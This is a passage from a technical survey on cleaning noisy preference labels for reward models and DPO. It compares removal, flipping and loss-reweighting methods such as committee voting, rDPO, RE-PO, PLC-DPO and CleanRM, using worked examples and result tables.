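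Small differences in the table mean little. When Yeh and Li removed 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of HH-RLHF by reward gap, the scores were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. They rise and fall for no obvious reason, so a difference of 0.3 could well be chance. The improvement from 6.00 to 6.33 is therefore weak evidence that reward-gap removal helps, especially since the researchers picked the best percentage to remove for each dataset. The drop to 5.25 after flipping is less likely to be chance.

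On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models voted against halved the average reward. Removing the pairs that a majority voted against gave the best result in the table, even though they include all of the pairs from the unanimous vote. Label quality alone can't easily explain both results.

The benchmark's other measure is how often GPT-4o rates an answer from a policy trained on cleaned data at least as high as the answer from the policy trained on uncleaned data. This measure also needs careful interpretation, because ties count in the cleaned policy's favour and two equally good policies would therefore score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods scored between 58% and 69%, but only three had a higher average reward than training without cleaning.

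Majority-vote removal also raised the average reward with training methods other than DPO, in 26 of 28 cases across seven methods and four datasets. With four other base models, it raised the average reward in all eight cases on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

### Why a committee can beat a single model

Voting among several reward models can identify flipped labels more precisely than a single model can. Suppose that 10% of labels are flipped and that each of six reward models judges 80% of pairs correctly, with independent mistakes. In every 100 pairs, a single model flags 8 of the 10 flipped labels and 18 correct ones, a precision of 31%. Flagging only the pairs where at least four of the six models disagree with the label catches about 9 of the flipped labels and only 1.5 correct ones, a precision of about 86%. Requiring all six to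 disagree makes false alarms very rare but catches fewer than three of the flipped labels.

Real reward models share many of their mistakes, such as the preference for confident answers described earlier, so the true benefit is smaller.

Yeh and Li offer a different explanation for the weak results of the GPT-4o judge. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has about an even chance of supporting the label and keeping the pair, while a committee gives mixed votes and is more likely to remove it. But their rule removes a pair only if at least four of the six models vote against the label. If the models vote at random, that happens only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the single judge does. The committee's advantage more likely comes from the quality of its models and from averaging out their separate mistakes.

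Voting also takes fairly little compute. For HH-RLHF, running the six public models takes less than six hours on four H200 GPUs, while training and running the eight reward-gap models takes just under 16 hours. The GPT-4o judge costs about $350.

### Why flipping often fails

Flipping repairs a pair only if the rejected response is a good answer that someone mislabelled. Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The responses to these prompts were generic or made up, and swapping the labels would not make either response good. Other flagged pairs were labelled correctly, so flipping them introduced new errors.

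The benchmark's training procedure may have made flipping look worse than it would for a reward model. The policy first learns to imitate the chosen responses, so if both responses to a prompt are harmful, flipping just gives it a different harmful response to imitate. A reward model only learns which of two responses to score higher, so such a pair should do less harm to a reward model.

Even when every pair has a right answer, removal can be the better choice. The earlier formula for the value of noisy labels extends to a group of flagged pairs. Let N be the number of other pairs in the dataset, and s the share of them with correct labels minus the share with wrong ones. These pairs are worth N × s² clean ones. If n flagged pairs are added with their labels flipped, and a share q of the original labels was wrong, the total becomes

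(N × s + n × (2q − 1))² / (N + n).

For a small group, this is larger than N × s² only if 2q − 1 is greater than s / 2. When the rest of the data is almost clean, s is close to 1, so flipping the flagged labels is better than removing the pairs only if more than 75% of those labels are wrong. Leaving the labels as they are is better than removing the pairs only if fewer than 25% are wrong. Between 25% and 75%, the right and wrong labels largely cancel out and mainly add noise, so removing the pairs is better.

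In the invented relabelling example from earlier, 60% of the 800 labels in the lowest band were wrong, in a dataset of 10,000 pairs.

| Treatment of the 800 pairs | Wrong labels left | Equivalent clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them | 1,265 of 10,000 | 5,580 |
| Flip them | 1,105 of 10,000 | 6,070 |
| Remove them | 785 of 9,200 | 6,330 |
| Remove 800 random pairs instead | about 1,164 of 9,200 | 5,130 |

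The cut-offs are approximate because the formula treats all pairs as equally informative. Another option is to give doubtful pairs a small weight, which avoids a hard choice between the three treatments.

The benchmark can't directly confirm this explanation because nobody knows which labels in the four datasets are wrong. Yeh and Li therefore couldn't measure what share of the bad labels each method found, or what share of the good labels it wrongly flagged. They recommend building a benchmark with some verified labels.

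### Perplexity with and without the prompt

Of the 13 methods, the one whose formula most resembles a reference-relative margin is the perplexity-ratio gap. It builds on the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) of a response:

IFD = perplexity of the response given the prompt / perplexity of the response alone.

An IFD above 1 means the prompt made the response harder to predict, while a low IFD means the prompt made it much easier. The same model computes both perplexities, so the one without the prompt serves as the reference. The gap is the chosen response's IFD minus the rejected response's.

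In the earlier worked example, the log-probabilities given the prompt were −120 for the chosen response's 80 tokens and −95 for the rejected response's 60. Suppose they are −150 and −130 without the prompt. The prompt then raises the log-probability per token by 0.375 for the chosen response and 0.583 for the rejected one. The IFDs are 0.69 and 0.56, a gap of +0.13. If the gap is read like a margin, it counts against the label, because the prompt raised the rejected response's log-probability per token more.

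Yeh and Li remove or flip the pairs with the smallest difference in IFD. If the difference is signed, their rule selects the pairs in which the prompt helped the chosen response most, which is the opposite of how a margin would be used, and it would keep the example pair. If they use the absolute difference, the rule selects pairs whose two responses depend on the prompt about equally.

Removing pairs by this rule raised the average reward on PKU-SafeRLHF (from 6.32 to 7.11) and HelpSteer2 (from 6.51 to 6.75) but lowered it on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Flipping them lowered it on all four datasets. The base model that computes the perplexities has had no preference training, so the score mainly reflects how closely a response is tied to its prompt, and a harmful answer can be tied to its prompt as closely as a helpful one.

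The paper presents none of the 13 methods as a margin between a policy and its reference, but its list of the compute it used calls the eight reward-gap models DPO models. If their rewards are DPO's implicit rewards, the reward-gap results are results for such margins, scored on the models' own training data. The paper doesn't explain how it computed those rewards, so the benchmark is at best indirect evidence about the margin.

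### Filters trained on human-verified labels

Flipping has worked well when the filter was more precise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* filters pairs with two explicit reward models. The first, the gold model, was trained only on pairs that people had checked under a strict protocol. The second was trained on labels from language models, which were given similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the version that best matched the human labels was kept. An existing label stays if the gold model and either the second model or the language-model judges agree with it. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labels.

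The developers tested the filter by having people judge random samples of the kept and the flipped pairs. The table shows how often people agreed with each decision.

| Filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Second model alone | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model alone | 84% | 88% |
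| Gold and second model | 86% | 92% |

Only about 60% of the older models' flips were right, short of the 75% needed under the rule above, so the pairs they flagged should be removed. The new filter's flips were right 92% of the time, well above that threshold. Combining the two older models brought no improvement, perhaps because they had similar training and made similar mistakes. Most of the new filter's performance came from the gold model.

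If the raters followed the same protocol as those who labelled the gold model's training data, they would share any bias built into it.

The value of the flipped pairs also depended on human labels. In the smaller first stage of the project, people and language models decided which labels to reverse. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on the filtered data averaged 79.0 across several benchmarks, and adding the flipped pairs raised this to 83.0. When the developers repeated the process without human guidance, adding the flipped pairs raised the average only from 74.2 to 74.5, and in most earlier rounds it made the model slightly worse. The final 8-billion-parameter model improved from 85.8 to 88.6 with flipped pairs, though some of that gain may come from having more data.

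*DT2IT-MRM* (2026) combines flipping and removal for reward models that also handle images. It sorts pairs by preference strength, flips the lower half of those with negative values, and then removes every pair that its trained reward model still disagrees with. It trains a new model on the result and repeats. When it cleans its accumulated training data again, it only removes pairs. Each repetition makes the data agree more with the model, which improves the data only as long as the model is right.

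### Two reward models that screen data for each other

Cleaning can also happen during training. In collaborative reward modeling, the method of Zhang and colleagues, two explicit reward models start training on the same data. For each batch:

1. Both models compute the reward gap of every pair.
2. Each selects the pairs with the highest gaps. If the estimated noise rate is 20%, it selects 80% of the batch, or 51 of 64 pairs.
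3. Each model trains on the pairs that the other one selected.

The exchange is meant to keep each model from reinforcing its own mistakes, as in the image-classification method *DivideMix*. Accuracy was lower when each model selected its own data. The reward model version also presents pairs in order from the largest gap to the smallest, so that the two models progress at a similar pace.

With 20% of the Skywork labels flipped, the method scored 78.8% on RewardBench, 9.4 points more than ordinary training. With 40% of the HH-RLHF labels flipped, it gained 9.9 points on RewardBench but only 1.1 on HH-RLHF's own test pairs. With no labels flipped, it raised the RewardBench score for HH-RLHF from 66.5% to 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues take the gains on unaltered data as a sign that the original labels were noisy. The ordering of the pairs may also have contributed, since removing either the ordering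 or the exchange of data reduced performance.

The same approach improved DPO policies. With 40% of labels flipped, GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer on 80% of helpfulness prompts, compared with 70% for ordinary DPO. However, all the added noise was random, and two models that have learned the same bias from the same data would pass each other labels that fit that bias.

### A cleaning procedure with a random-removal control

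Training on fewer pairs can change a model even if the removed labels were no worse than the rest. Developers should therefore compare a cleaned dataset with one of equal size made by removing pairs at random. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained an initial reward model on HH-RLHF, kept the pairs with the largest absolute reward gaps, trained a new reward model on those and used it for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared the resulting policies' answers with the dataset's chosen responses. The table shows the policies' win rates in percent. For the random and selected pairs, it gives the best result across several subset sizes.

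| Model | All pairs | Random pairs | Largest absolute gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO only | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 |

For Mistral-7B, random removal alone seemed to add more than four points. Without this control, the whole gain of nearly eleven points would have looked like an effect of selection. Selection did beat random removal in almost every comparison at equal sizes, so part of the benefit came from selection.

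The experiment in the last row is a rare direct test of removing data by the reference-relative margin of a DPO policy. But Lin and colleagues used the margin's absolute value, so they kept the pairs with strongly negative margins, whose labels are the most likely to be flipped. Their method is therefore closer to selecting pairs by difficulty than to removing errors. On HH-RLHF test pairs, the reward models trained on their filtered data were about as accurate as the others, but more confident in the recorded labels.

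A developer who wants to clean a dataset before training a reward model could proceed as follows:

1. Have people check two sets of pairs, one to guide the cleaning and one for the final test. Both should include pairs in which a suspected bias and the right answer disagree.
2. Train a reward model on the uncleaned data with several random seeds. Record its accuracy and average reward gap on the final test set, and how much they vary between seeds.
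3. Score every pair with models that did not train on it. Add a second opinion from a model with different training data, such as a public reward model or one trained on checked pairs.
4. Divide the pairs into bands by score and, within each band, by task and by any suspected bias. *CleanRM* gives a reason for the finer groups: annotators who value emotional support may choose a worse answer on some prompts and label others perfectly well.
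5. Have people relabel a sample from each group, with options for "tie" and "both bad".
6. Remove pairs with unusable prompts or two bad responses wherever the checks find them. Among the rest, leave a group alone if fewer than about a quarter of its labels are wrong, flip it if more than about three quarters are, and otherwise remove it.
7. Build a control by removing the same number of pairs at random, with the same mix of tasks. If the plan includes flipping, build another version that removes those pairs instead.
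8. Train reward models on all versions with the same settings, seeds and number of training steps.
9. Compare them on the final test set, separately for each task and for pairs on either side of the suspected bias. Adopt the cleaned data only if its lead over the random control is larger than the variation between seeds.
10. Use the best reward models to pick among many responses to new prompts, and have people judge the picks without knowing which model made them.

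## Reweighting pairs and correcting the loss during training

Removing or flipping pairs before training turns an uncertain score into a fixed decision. A developer can instead keep every pair and adjust the loss on each one, so that a doubtful label has less influence or counts in favour of the other response. Most such methods recompute the correction as the model learns, which makes them flexible but also lets the model's mistakes affect its own training data.

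### What a weight does

Let m be the reference-relative margin of a DPO policy, or the reward gap of a reward model. The weighted Bradley-Terry loss gives a weight w to the recorded label and the rest to the reversed label:

loss = −w log σ(m) − (1 − w) log σ(−m).

This is the earlier loss for divided labellers with w in place of α. Its slope is σ(m) − w, so training moves the margin towards the point where σ(m) = w. A weight of 1 gives the ordinary loss, and a weight of 0 gives the loss for the flipped label. A weight of 1/2 treats the pair as a tie and pulls the margin towards zero. Unlike ignoring the pair, this reduces any preference the model has between the two responses.

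Luo and colleagues put the weight inside the logarithm instead:

loss = −log [w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m)].

Here w is the probability that the label matches the true preference. At w = 1/2 the bracket equals 1/2 for any margin, so the pair has no influence. The table compares how strongly each loss pushes the margin towards the recorded label. Negative numbers indicate a push towards the other response.

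| Weight w | First loss, m = +2 | First loss, m = −2 | Second loss, m = +2 | Second loss, m = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.88 | −0.12 | −0.88 | −0.12 |

The two losses agree at weights of 1 and 0 but differ in between. At w = 0.8, a label that the model strongly contradicts keeps most of its influence under the first loss but only about a quarter under the second.

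### One correction for every pair

The simplest methods use the same weight for all pairs. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, sets w = 1 − ε in the first loss, where ε is the share of flipped labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this biases the result, and they propose robust DPO (rDPO):

loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

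The minus sign is the important difference. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20% of labels reduces a 90% preference to 74%, and ordinary training moves the model's probability towards 0.74. With ε = 0.2, cDPO smooths these already noisy labels and moves the probability towards 0.64, while rDPO corrects for the flips and moves it back towards 0.90. All three values are above one half, so a model that fitted them exactly would rank the responses correctly under any of the three losses. The losses differ in practice because data is limited and training is incomplete.

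At ε = 0.2, rDPO multiplies the loss for the recorded label by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the reversed one. Its push towards the recorded label is always 0.33 stronger than in ordinary DPO, even when the model already supports that label. For a single pair with one label, the loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. Contrary labels on similar pairs have to limit the margin, so a model with enough capacity to memorise individual pairs could fit the flipped ones even faster than under ordinary DPO.

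The same correction applies to reward models, with the reward gap in place of the margin. Chowdhury and colleagues tested both versions on film reviews written by GPT-2, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward, after flipping 40% of the training labels. Policies trained by reinforcement learning on an ordinary reward model earned a mean reward of 0.78. Training the reward model with the conservative loss raised this to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94, compared with 0.99 when the labels were clean. Policies trained directly on the pairs earned 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO. The conservative loss improved results when used to train a reward model but made direct training worse. The task is very easy by current standards.

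Both methods need the noise rate, which Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning by cross-validation. Neither method identifies which labels are wrong or recovers the information that noise destroys. By Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, rDPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean data, the same factor as in the earlier calculation for reward models.

### Estimating whether each label is right

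Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a separate weight for every label. Let η be the reliability of the annotator, meaning the share of that person's labels that are right. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a given label is right is

w = σ(m) η / [σ(m) η + σ(−m)(1 − η)].

For each batch, the method computes w for every pair and trains the policy on the first weighted loss above. It then moves each annotator's η, which starts at 0.9, a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in that batch.

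In terms of log-odds, the formula simply adds the annotator's record to the margin:

ln(w / (1 − w)) = m + ln(η / (1 − η)).

With η = 0.9 the second term is 2.20, so w drops below one half only when the margin is below −2.20. At the start of training, when margins are near zero, every w is close to 0.9 and the loss is nearly the same as the cDPO loss with ε = 0.1.

When η is above one half, a low w weakens the update without reversing it, because w is still larger than σ(m) and the push w − σ(m) still favours the recorded label. At a margin of −2, the push falls from 0.88 under ordinary DPO to 0.43, and at −4 it falls from 0.98 to 0.12. Cao and colleagues describe a low w as reversing the update, but this happens only for annotators estimated to be wrong more often than right. With a single η for the whole dataset, the method gives the same updates as the second loss in the table with w =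 η for every pair.

Cao and colleagues had no annotator identities in the main experiments, so they used a single η. The table gives the policies' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 40.8 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7 | 41.3 |
| rDPO | 28.1 | 37.3 |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5 | 44.1 |

The seven-point gain for Mistral depends on η's starting value and how quickly it is updated. Starting η at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 gave win rates of about 31%, a gain of only two to three points. Updating η more slowly gave 30–31%. The main results use the best setting from this comparison, so some of the gain probably comes from choosing that setting on the same benchmark.

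The method can use more information when the data show who gave each label. On MultiPref, with 227 annotators, it raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. In a controlled test with randomly flipped labels, the estimated reliabilities stayed close to the true ones. But the proof that they converge to the true values assumes that the model's preference probabilities are already correct. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. Annotators who share a bias that the policy has learned would also look reliable.

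### PLC-DPO on one pair

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues released in August 2026, allows that each label may be right (clean), reversed (flip), or uninformative because the pair is close (tie). It uses no outside reward model or trusted set. The example below applies the method to one invented pair, using the settings from the main experiments, including β = 0.01. The published settings omit the three starting weights, so the example assumes 0.8 for clean and 0.1 each for flip and tie.

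1. **Compute the margin.** The policy has gained 5 over the reference on the chosen response and 35 on the rejected one. The margin is 0.01 × (5 − 35) = −0.30.
2. **Standardise it.** The method keeps a running mean and variance of recent margins, each made up of 98% of its old value and 2% of the current batch's. If the mean is 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.25, the standardised margin is z = (−0.30 − 0.10) / 0.25 = −1.6.
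3. **Turn it into three weights.** The scores are ln 0.8 + z/0.55 for clean, ln 0.1 − z/0.55 for flip and ln 0.1 − |z|/1.15 for tie. Exponentiating them and dividing by their sum gives 2% for clean, 96% for flip and 1% for tie, after rounding.
4. **Mix three losses in those proportions.** The clean loss is −log σ(m), the flip loss is −log σ(−m), and the tie loss is log(1 + e^|m|), which pulls the margin towards zero from either side.
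5. **Measure confidence.** The largest weight is rescaled so that an even three-way split counts as 0 and certainty as 1, then raised to the power 0.8. Here the result is 0.96.
6. **Blend with ordinary DPO.** For the first 7% of training the method uses only the ordinary loss. After that, the maximum share of the corrected loss rises to 0.85. At the maximum, this pair's loss is 0.85 × 0.96 = 81% corrected and 19% ordinary.

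Under ordinary DPO, the pair would push the margin towards the recorded label with a strength of 0.57. Under PLC-DPO the push is −0.21, so the policy learns the opposite preference, but more weakly than it would from a flipped label.

The calculation reuses log-probabilities that DPO needs anyway, and it added no measurable training time. But step 2 can favor flip over clean on correctly labeled pairs. With the assumed starting weights, this happens whenever z is below −0.57. If margins are normally distributed, that is 28% of pairs in a dataset with no wrong labels. Cho and colleagues published a similar figure. When they corrupted 5% of labels, flip had the largest weight on 26% of pairs.

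### How much PLC-DPO improves policies

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with five other robust methods in 57 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. They measured each method's win rate against a DPO policy trained on the same data, so 50% means no improvement. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, and the next-best method, rDPO, averaged 55.5%. The comparison also included ROPO, which reduces the weight of suspect pairs or discards them but never reverses a label.

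| Training data | Combinations | PLC-DPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 21 | 60.7 | 45.4 | 59.6 |
| Golden HH | 15 | 74.3 | 78.9 | 39.0 |
| Nectar-60k | 14 | 50.6 | 49.2 | 34.6 |
| ORPO-mix-40k | 7 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| All | 57 | 60.5 | 55.5 | 46.7 |

The average hides large differences between datasets. PLC-DPO led by about one point on UltraFeedback, lost to rDPO on Golden HH and was level with DPO on the other two datasets. Its main strength was avoiding very low scores. Its lowest was 41.2, compared with 12.7 for ROPO. It gained more when there were errors to correct. With 30% of labels flipped, it won 72.3% of comparisons on Nectar and 69.5% on ORPO-mix, compared with 69.3% and 68.7% for ROPO. Reversing suspect labels therefore added only one to three points over ROPO, which never reverses them.

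An explicit reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series judged these comparisons, and its scores may reflect the same preferences as the training data. Cho and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge some answers from the Qwen2.5-7B policies. PLC-DPO still beat DPO, with win rates of 56.75% on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 61.25% on the 80 Vicuna prompts. It led ROPO by 0.25 points (half a win) on AlpacaEval 2 and by about six points on Vicuna.

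Results also vary with the random seed. Three DPO policies trained with different seeds averaged a 41.3% win rate against a fixed DPO run on Vicuna, instead of the expected 50%, with a standard deviation of 7.8. Three PLC-DPO runs averaged 66.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.0. The improvement over DPO is too large to be due to chance, but many of the gaps between the robust methods could be.

Cho and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The win rates are averages over four benchmarks.

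| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0 |
| No tie state | 57.6 |
| No running statistics | 57.5 |
| Lower weights for uncertain pairs, no correction | 53.4 |
| No flip state | 51.6 |
| No warm-up or confidence step | 48.9 |

The flip state accounts for most of the gain. Without both the warm-up and the confidence step (last row), the method does slightly worse than DPO. The confidence step may be the more important of the two. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter model, setting the warm-up to zero while keeping the confidence step gave 57.9%, almost the same as the 58.3% with the default warm-up.

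### Do the flip weights find flipped labels?

With 20% of labels flipped, the flip weight separated planted flips from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.731. The weight averaged 0.47 on the flips and 0.20 on the rest. It did much worse in another test, where Cho and colleagues planted flips on pairs they call hard. Its AUROC there was 0.29 with 5% of labels corrupted, 0.37 with 10%, 0.49 with 20% and 0.59 with 30%.

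Values below 0.5 mean that the planted flips looked less suspicious than the other labels. Cho and colleagues caution that the other labels include natural errors, but random errors would only move the values toward 0.5, not below it. The policy may already have disagreed with many of the original labels on hard pairs, so flipping those labels brought them into line with the policy. If so, the weight was measuring disagreement with the policy, as its formula implies, and whether a label had been flipped was a poor guide to whether it was wrong.

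On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with no planted errors, the flip weight predicted whether a separate reward model would disagree with the label, with an AUROC of 0.779. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of labels. This suggests that the flip weights are not arbitrary. But the reward model came from the same Skywork series as the main judge, so the test doesn't show whether people would also have rejected those labels.

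The tie weight is a weak detector of ties. Cho and colleagues mixed in pairs whose two responses had received equal scores, then scored the data with a policy trained on the original set. The tie weight averaged 0.094 on the equal pairs and 0.084 on the others, and its AUROC was 0.619. The flip weight detected the equal pairs better, with an AUROC of 0.659. When a label is chosen at random between two equal responses, the method often can't tell a tie from a wrong label. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO still grew from 8 to 18.5 points as the share of equal pairs rose to 30%.

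### Self-confirmation

A model that corrects its own labels can reinforce its own mistakes. If the invented pair above was labelled correctly, PLC-DPO trains the policy on the wrong preference and lowers the margin further. When this pair or a similar one comes up again, the policy contradicts the label more strongly and the flip weight is higher. The correction produced this growing confidence, which looks like evidence of a bad label.

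In PLC-DPO, the reference model stays fixed, so the policy can't move its own baseline. The gradient doesn't pass through the three weights, so the policy can't lower its loss by reclassifying a pair. The warm-up and the confidence step limit the effect of early guesses. Cho and colleagues found that the first fifth of training contributed only 1.9% of the total correction.

They also extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training, using data with 20% of labels flipped. If early mistakes had been compounding, the longer delay should have improved detection. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.731 to 0.734, while the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. This is reasonable evidence that random flips don't cause errors to compound.

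It provides little information about biased labels. During the warm-up, the policy trains on the uncorrected labels and learns any bias that most of them share. The correction then flips labels that go against the bias. In the earlier length example, PLC-DPO would tend to flip the correct labels that favour a short answer. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin can also mislead when the policy and the reference share systematic errors. A longer warm-up would not remove either problem, because more training on the same labels teaches the same bias.

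### Correcting only the labels that the model contradicts

Reliability-weighted DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, is designed to leave most labels unchanged. It uses the second loss from the start of this section, plus a penalty for every weight below 1. Labels that the policy supports or only mildly contradicts keep a weight of exactly 1. The penalty stops growing once a weight is low enough, so with suitable settings the method can completely reverse a strongly contradicted label.

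Whether the method ever reverses a label depends on its settings. With those used for the language model, a label 1.6 robust standard deviations below zero gets a weight of 0.72 on the first pass, and no weight can settle below 0.54, where a pair has almost no influence under this loss. In practice, the method therefore nearly ignores suspect labels but never reverses them, which is cautious given that at most half of the labels it flagged were wrong.

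Luo and colleagues also tested PLC-DPO in their simulations with clear-cut flips, described earlier. They counted a pair as flagged if its flip weight was the largest.

| Method | Flips flagged | Good labels flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 99% | 15% | 35% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 95% | 0.8% | 91% |
| Discarding the worst-fitting labels | 94% | 0.4% | 95% |

PLC-DPO caught nearly every flip but also flagged almost two good labels per flip, probably because it subtracts the mean margin, as explained earlier. The last row shows an older, simple method that leaves out a fixed share of labels while fitting the model. It did as well as either of the newer methods on this task. The comparison overstates how well all three methods work because it uses clear-cut flips, which are the easiest to find.

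### Better policies without better detection

On real text, accurate flags mattered less than one would expect. The next table compares policies from the UltraFeedback experiment by Luo and colleagues described earlier, with results averaged over noise levels of 10%, 20% and 30%. Win rates are against a policy trained with DPO on the unflipped labels, and accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the policy's margin ranks correctly. The last column shows the share of each method's total correction that fell on flipped pairs. Random placement would give 20%.

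| Method | Win rate | Accuracy | Correction on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.7 | 65.2 | – |
| cDPO | 36.8 | 66.2 | – |
| rDPO | 45.3 | 64.6 | – |
| PLC-DPO | 54.0 | 62.4 | 20% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 54.1 | 63.0 | 40% |

PLC-DPO applied its corrections equally to flipped and unflipped pairs, yet its policies were as good as those from the more selective method. Both methods also beat DPO slightly when no labels had been flipped. Luo and colleagues recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the finished policy, which may have memorised some of the flipped labels, so the corrections may have targeted flipped pairs better earlier in training. Even so, it is hard to attribute most of the gain to finding the planted errors.

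cDPO spreads the correction evenly by design and did worse than DPO, so even spreading can't be the whole explanation either. PLC-DPO corrects the pairs on which the policy has a low margin, which include difficult pairs and natural errors as well as planted flips. Weakening the influence of these pairs may help for the reasons given earlier for discarding hard pairs.

The accuracy column matters more than the win rates for anyone training a reward model, because reward models are used to rank responses. The two methods that produced the best policies ranked test pairs least accurately, while cDPO, which produced the worst policies, ranked them most accurately. Both measures are imperfect, since some of UltraFeedback's labels on the test pairs are wrong and the win rates come from a Skywork reward model with its own biases. Even so, a higher win rate for a DPO policy is poor evidence that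 the same correction would improve a reward model.

### Correcting reward models without a reference score

Two recent methods train explicit reward models without scoring responses relative to a reference model. Both learn from labels on individual responses, such as "helpful" or "not helpful", rather than from pairs. Both also rely on optimal transport, which matches one set of points with another so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible.

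SelectiveRM, the method of Pan and colleagues, matches labelled responses with the reward model's predictions. A match is good if the two responses have similar internal representations and the label agrees with the predicted reward. SelectiveRM matches only a set share of the responses and leaves out those that match worst, so they have no effect on training. Ordinary optimal transport would have to match all of them, including those with wrong labels. The best share was roughly one minus the noise rate, so the method needs an estimate of that rate.

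On HelpSteer, comparing similar responses and leaving labels out each brought most of the gain in R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the model explains. R² was 0.09 with ordinary training, 0.26 with only the comparison of similar responses, 0.28 with only the option to leave labels out, and 0.31 with both.

*CleanRM* instead keeps every label and corrects its loss. It uses a small clean set, 5% of the training data, to estimate two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response was labelled bad, and ν, the chance that a bad one was labelled good. It adjusts these rates until the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar responses. The loss for a response labelled good is then

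[(1 − ν) × loss for "good" − μ × loss for "bad"] / (1 − μ − ν).

If both rates equal ε, this correction is the same as rDPO's. With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, the corrected loss for an example labeled "good" is 1.29 times the loss for "good" minus 0.29 times the loss for "bad".

The *CleanRM* experiments include SelectiveRM, which allows a direct comparison. The figures are R² on clean test labels, and a negative value means the model's predictions are worse than always predicting the average.

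| Dataset | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

CleanRM did best, but it had clean labels that SelectiveRM lacked. Separate error rates were essential, since using one rate for the whole dataset cut R² on HelpSteer from 0.34 to 0.10. The better reward models also led to safer policies. After reinforcement learning, a Qwen3-8B policy scored 0.79 on the safety test HarmBench with CleanRM, 0.73 with SelectiveRM and 0.67 with ordinary training.

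The simulated noise suited CleanRM because the researchers set each response's flip rate from another reward model's predictions. The rates therefore varied smoothly with content, and a model that reads the same content could learn them. Real annotators' errors may be less regular.

The two methods should also respond differently to systematic bias. If eight of ten very similar responses carry the same biased label, SelectiveRM will leave out the two correct labels once the reward model's predictions follow the majority, because those two fit the predictions worst. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes clean labels are more consistent than noisy ones. CleanRM could in principle learn that the eight are wrong if its clean set contains similar responses with correct labels.

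Extending *CleanRM* to preference pairs is still future work. The formula carries over easily, as rDPO with a separate error rate ε for each pair, but it becomes unstable on close comparisons, where ε approaches one half. At ε = 0.1, the recorded label has a weight of 1.13 and the reversed one −0.13. At 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2, and at 0.45 they are 5.5 and −4.5. A small error in estimating ε could therefore give the least reliable labels the most influence. Capping ε, or dropping pairs with ε near one half, would limit this effect.
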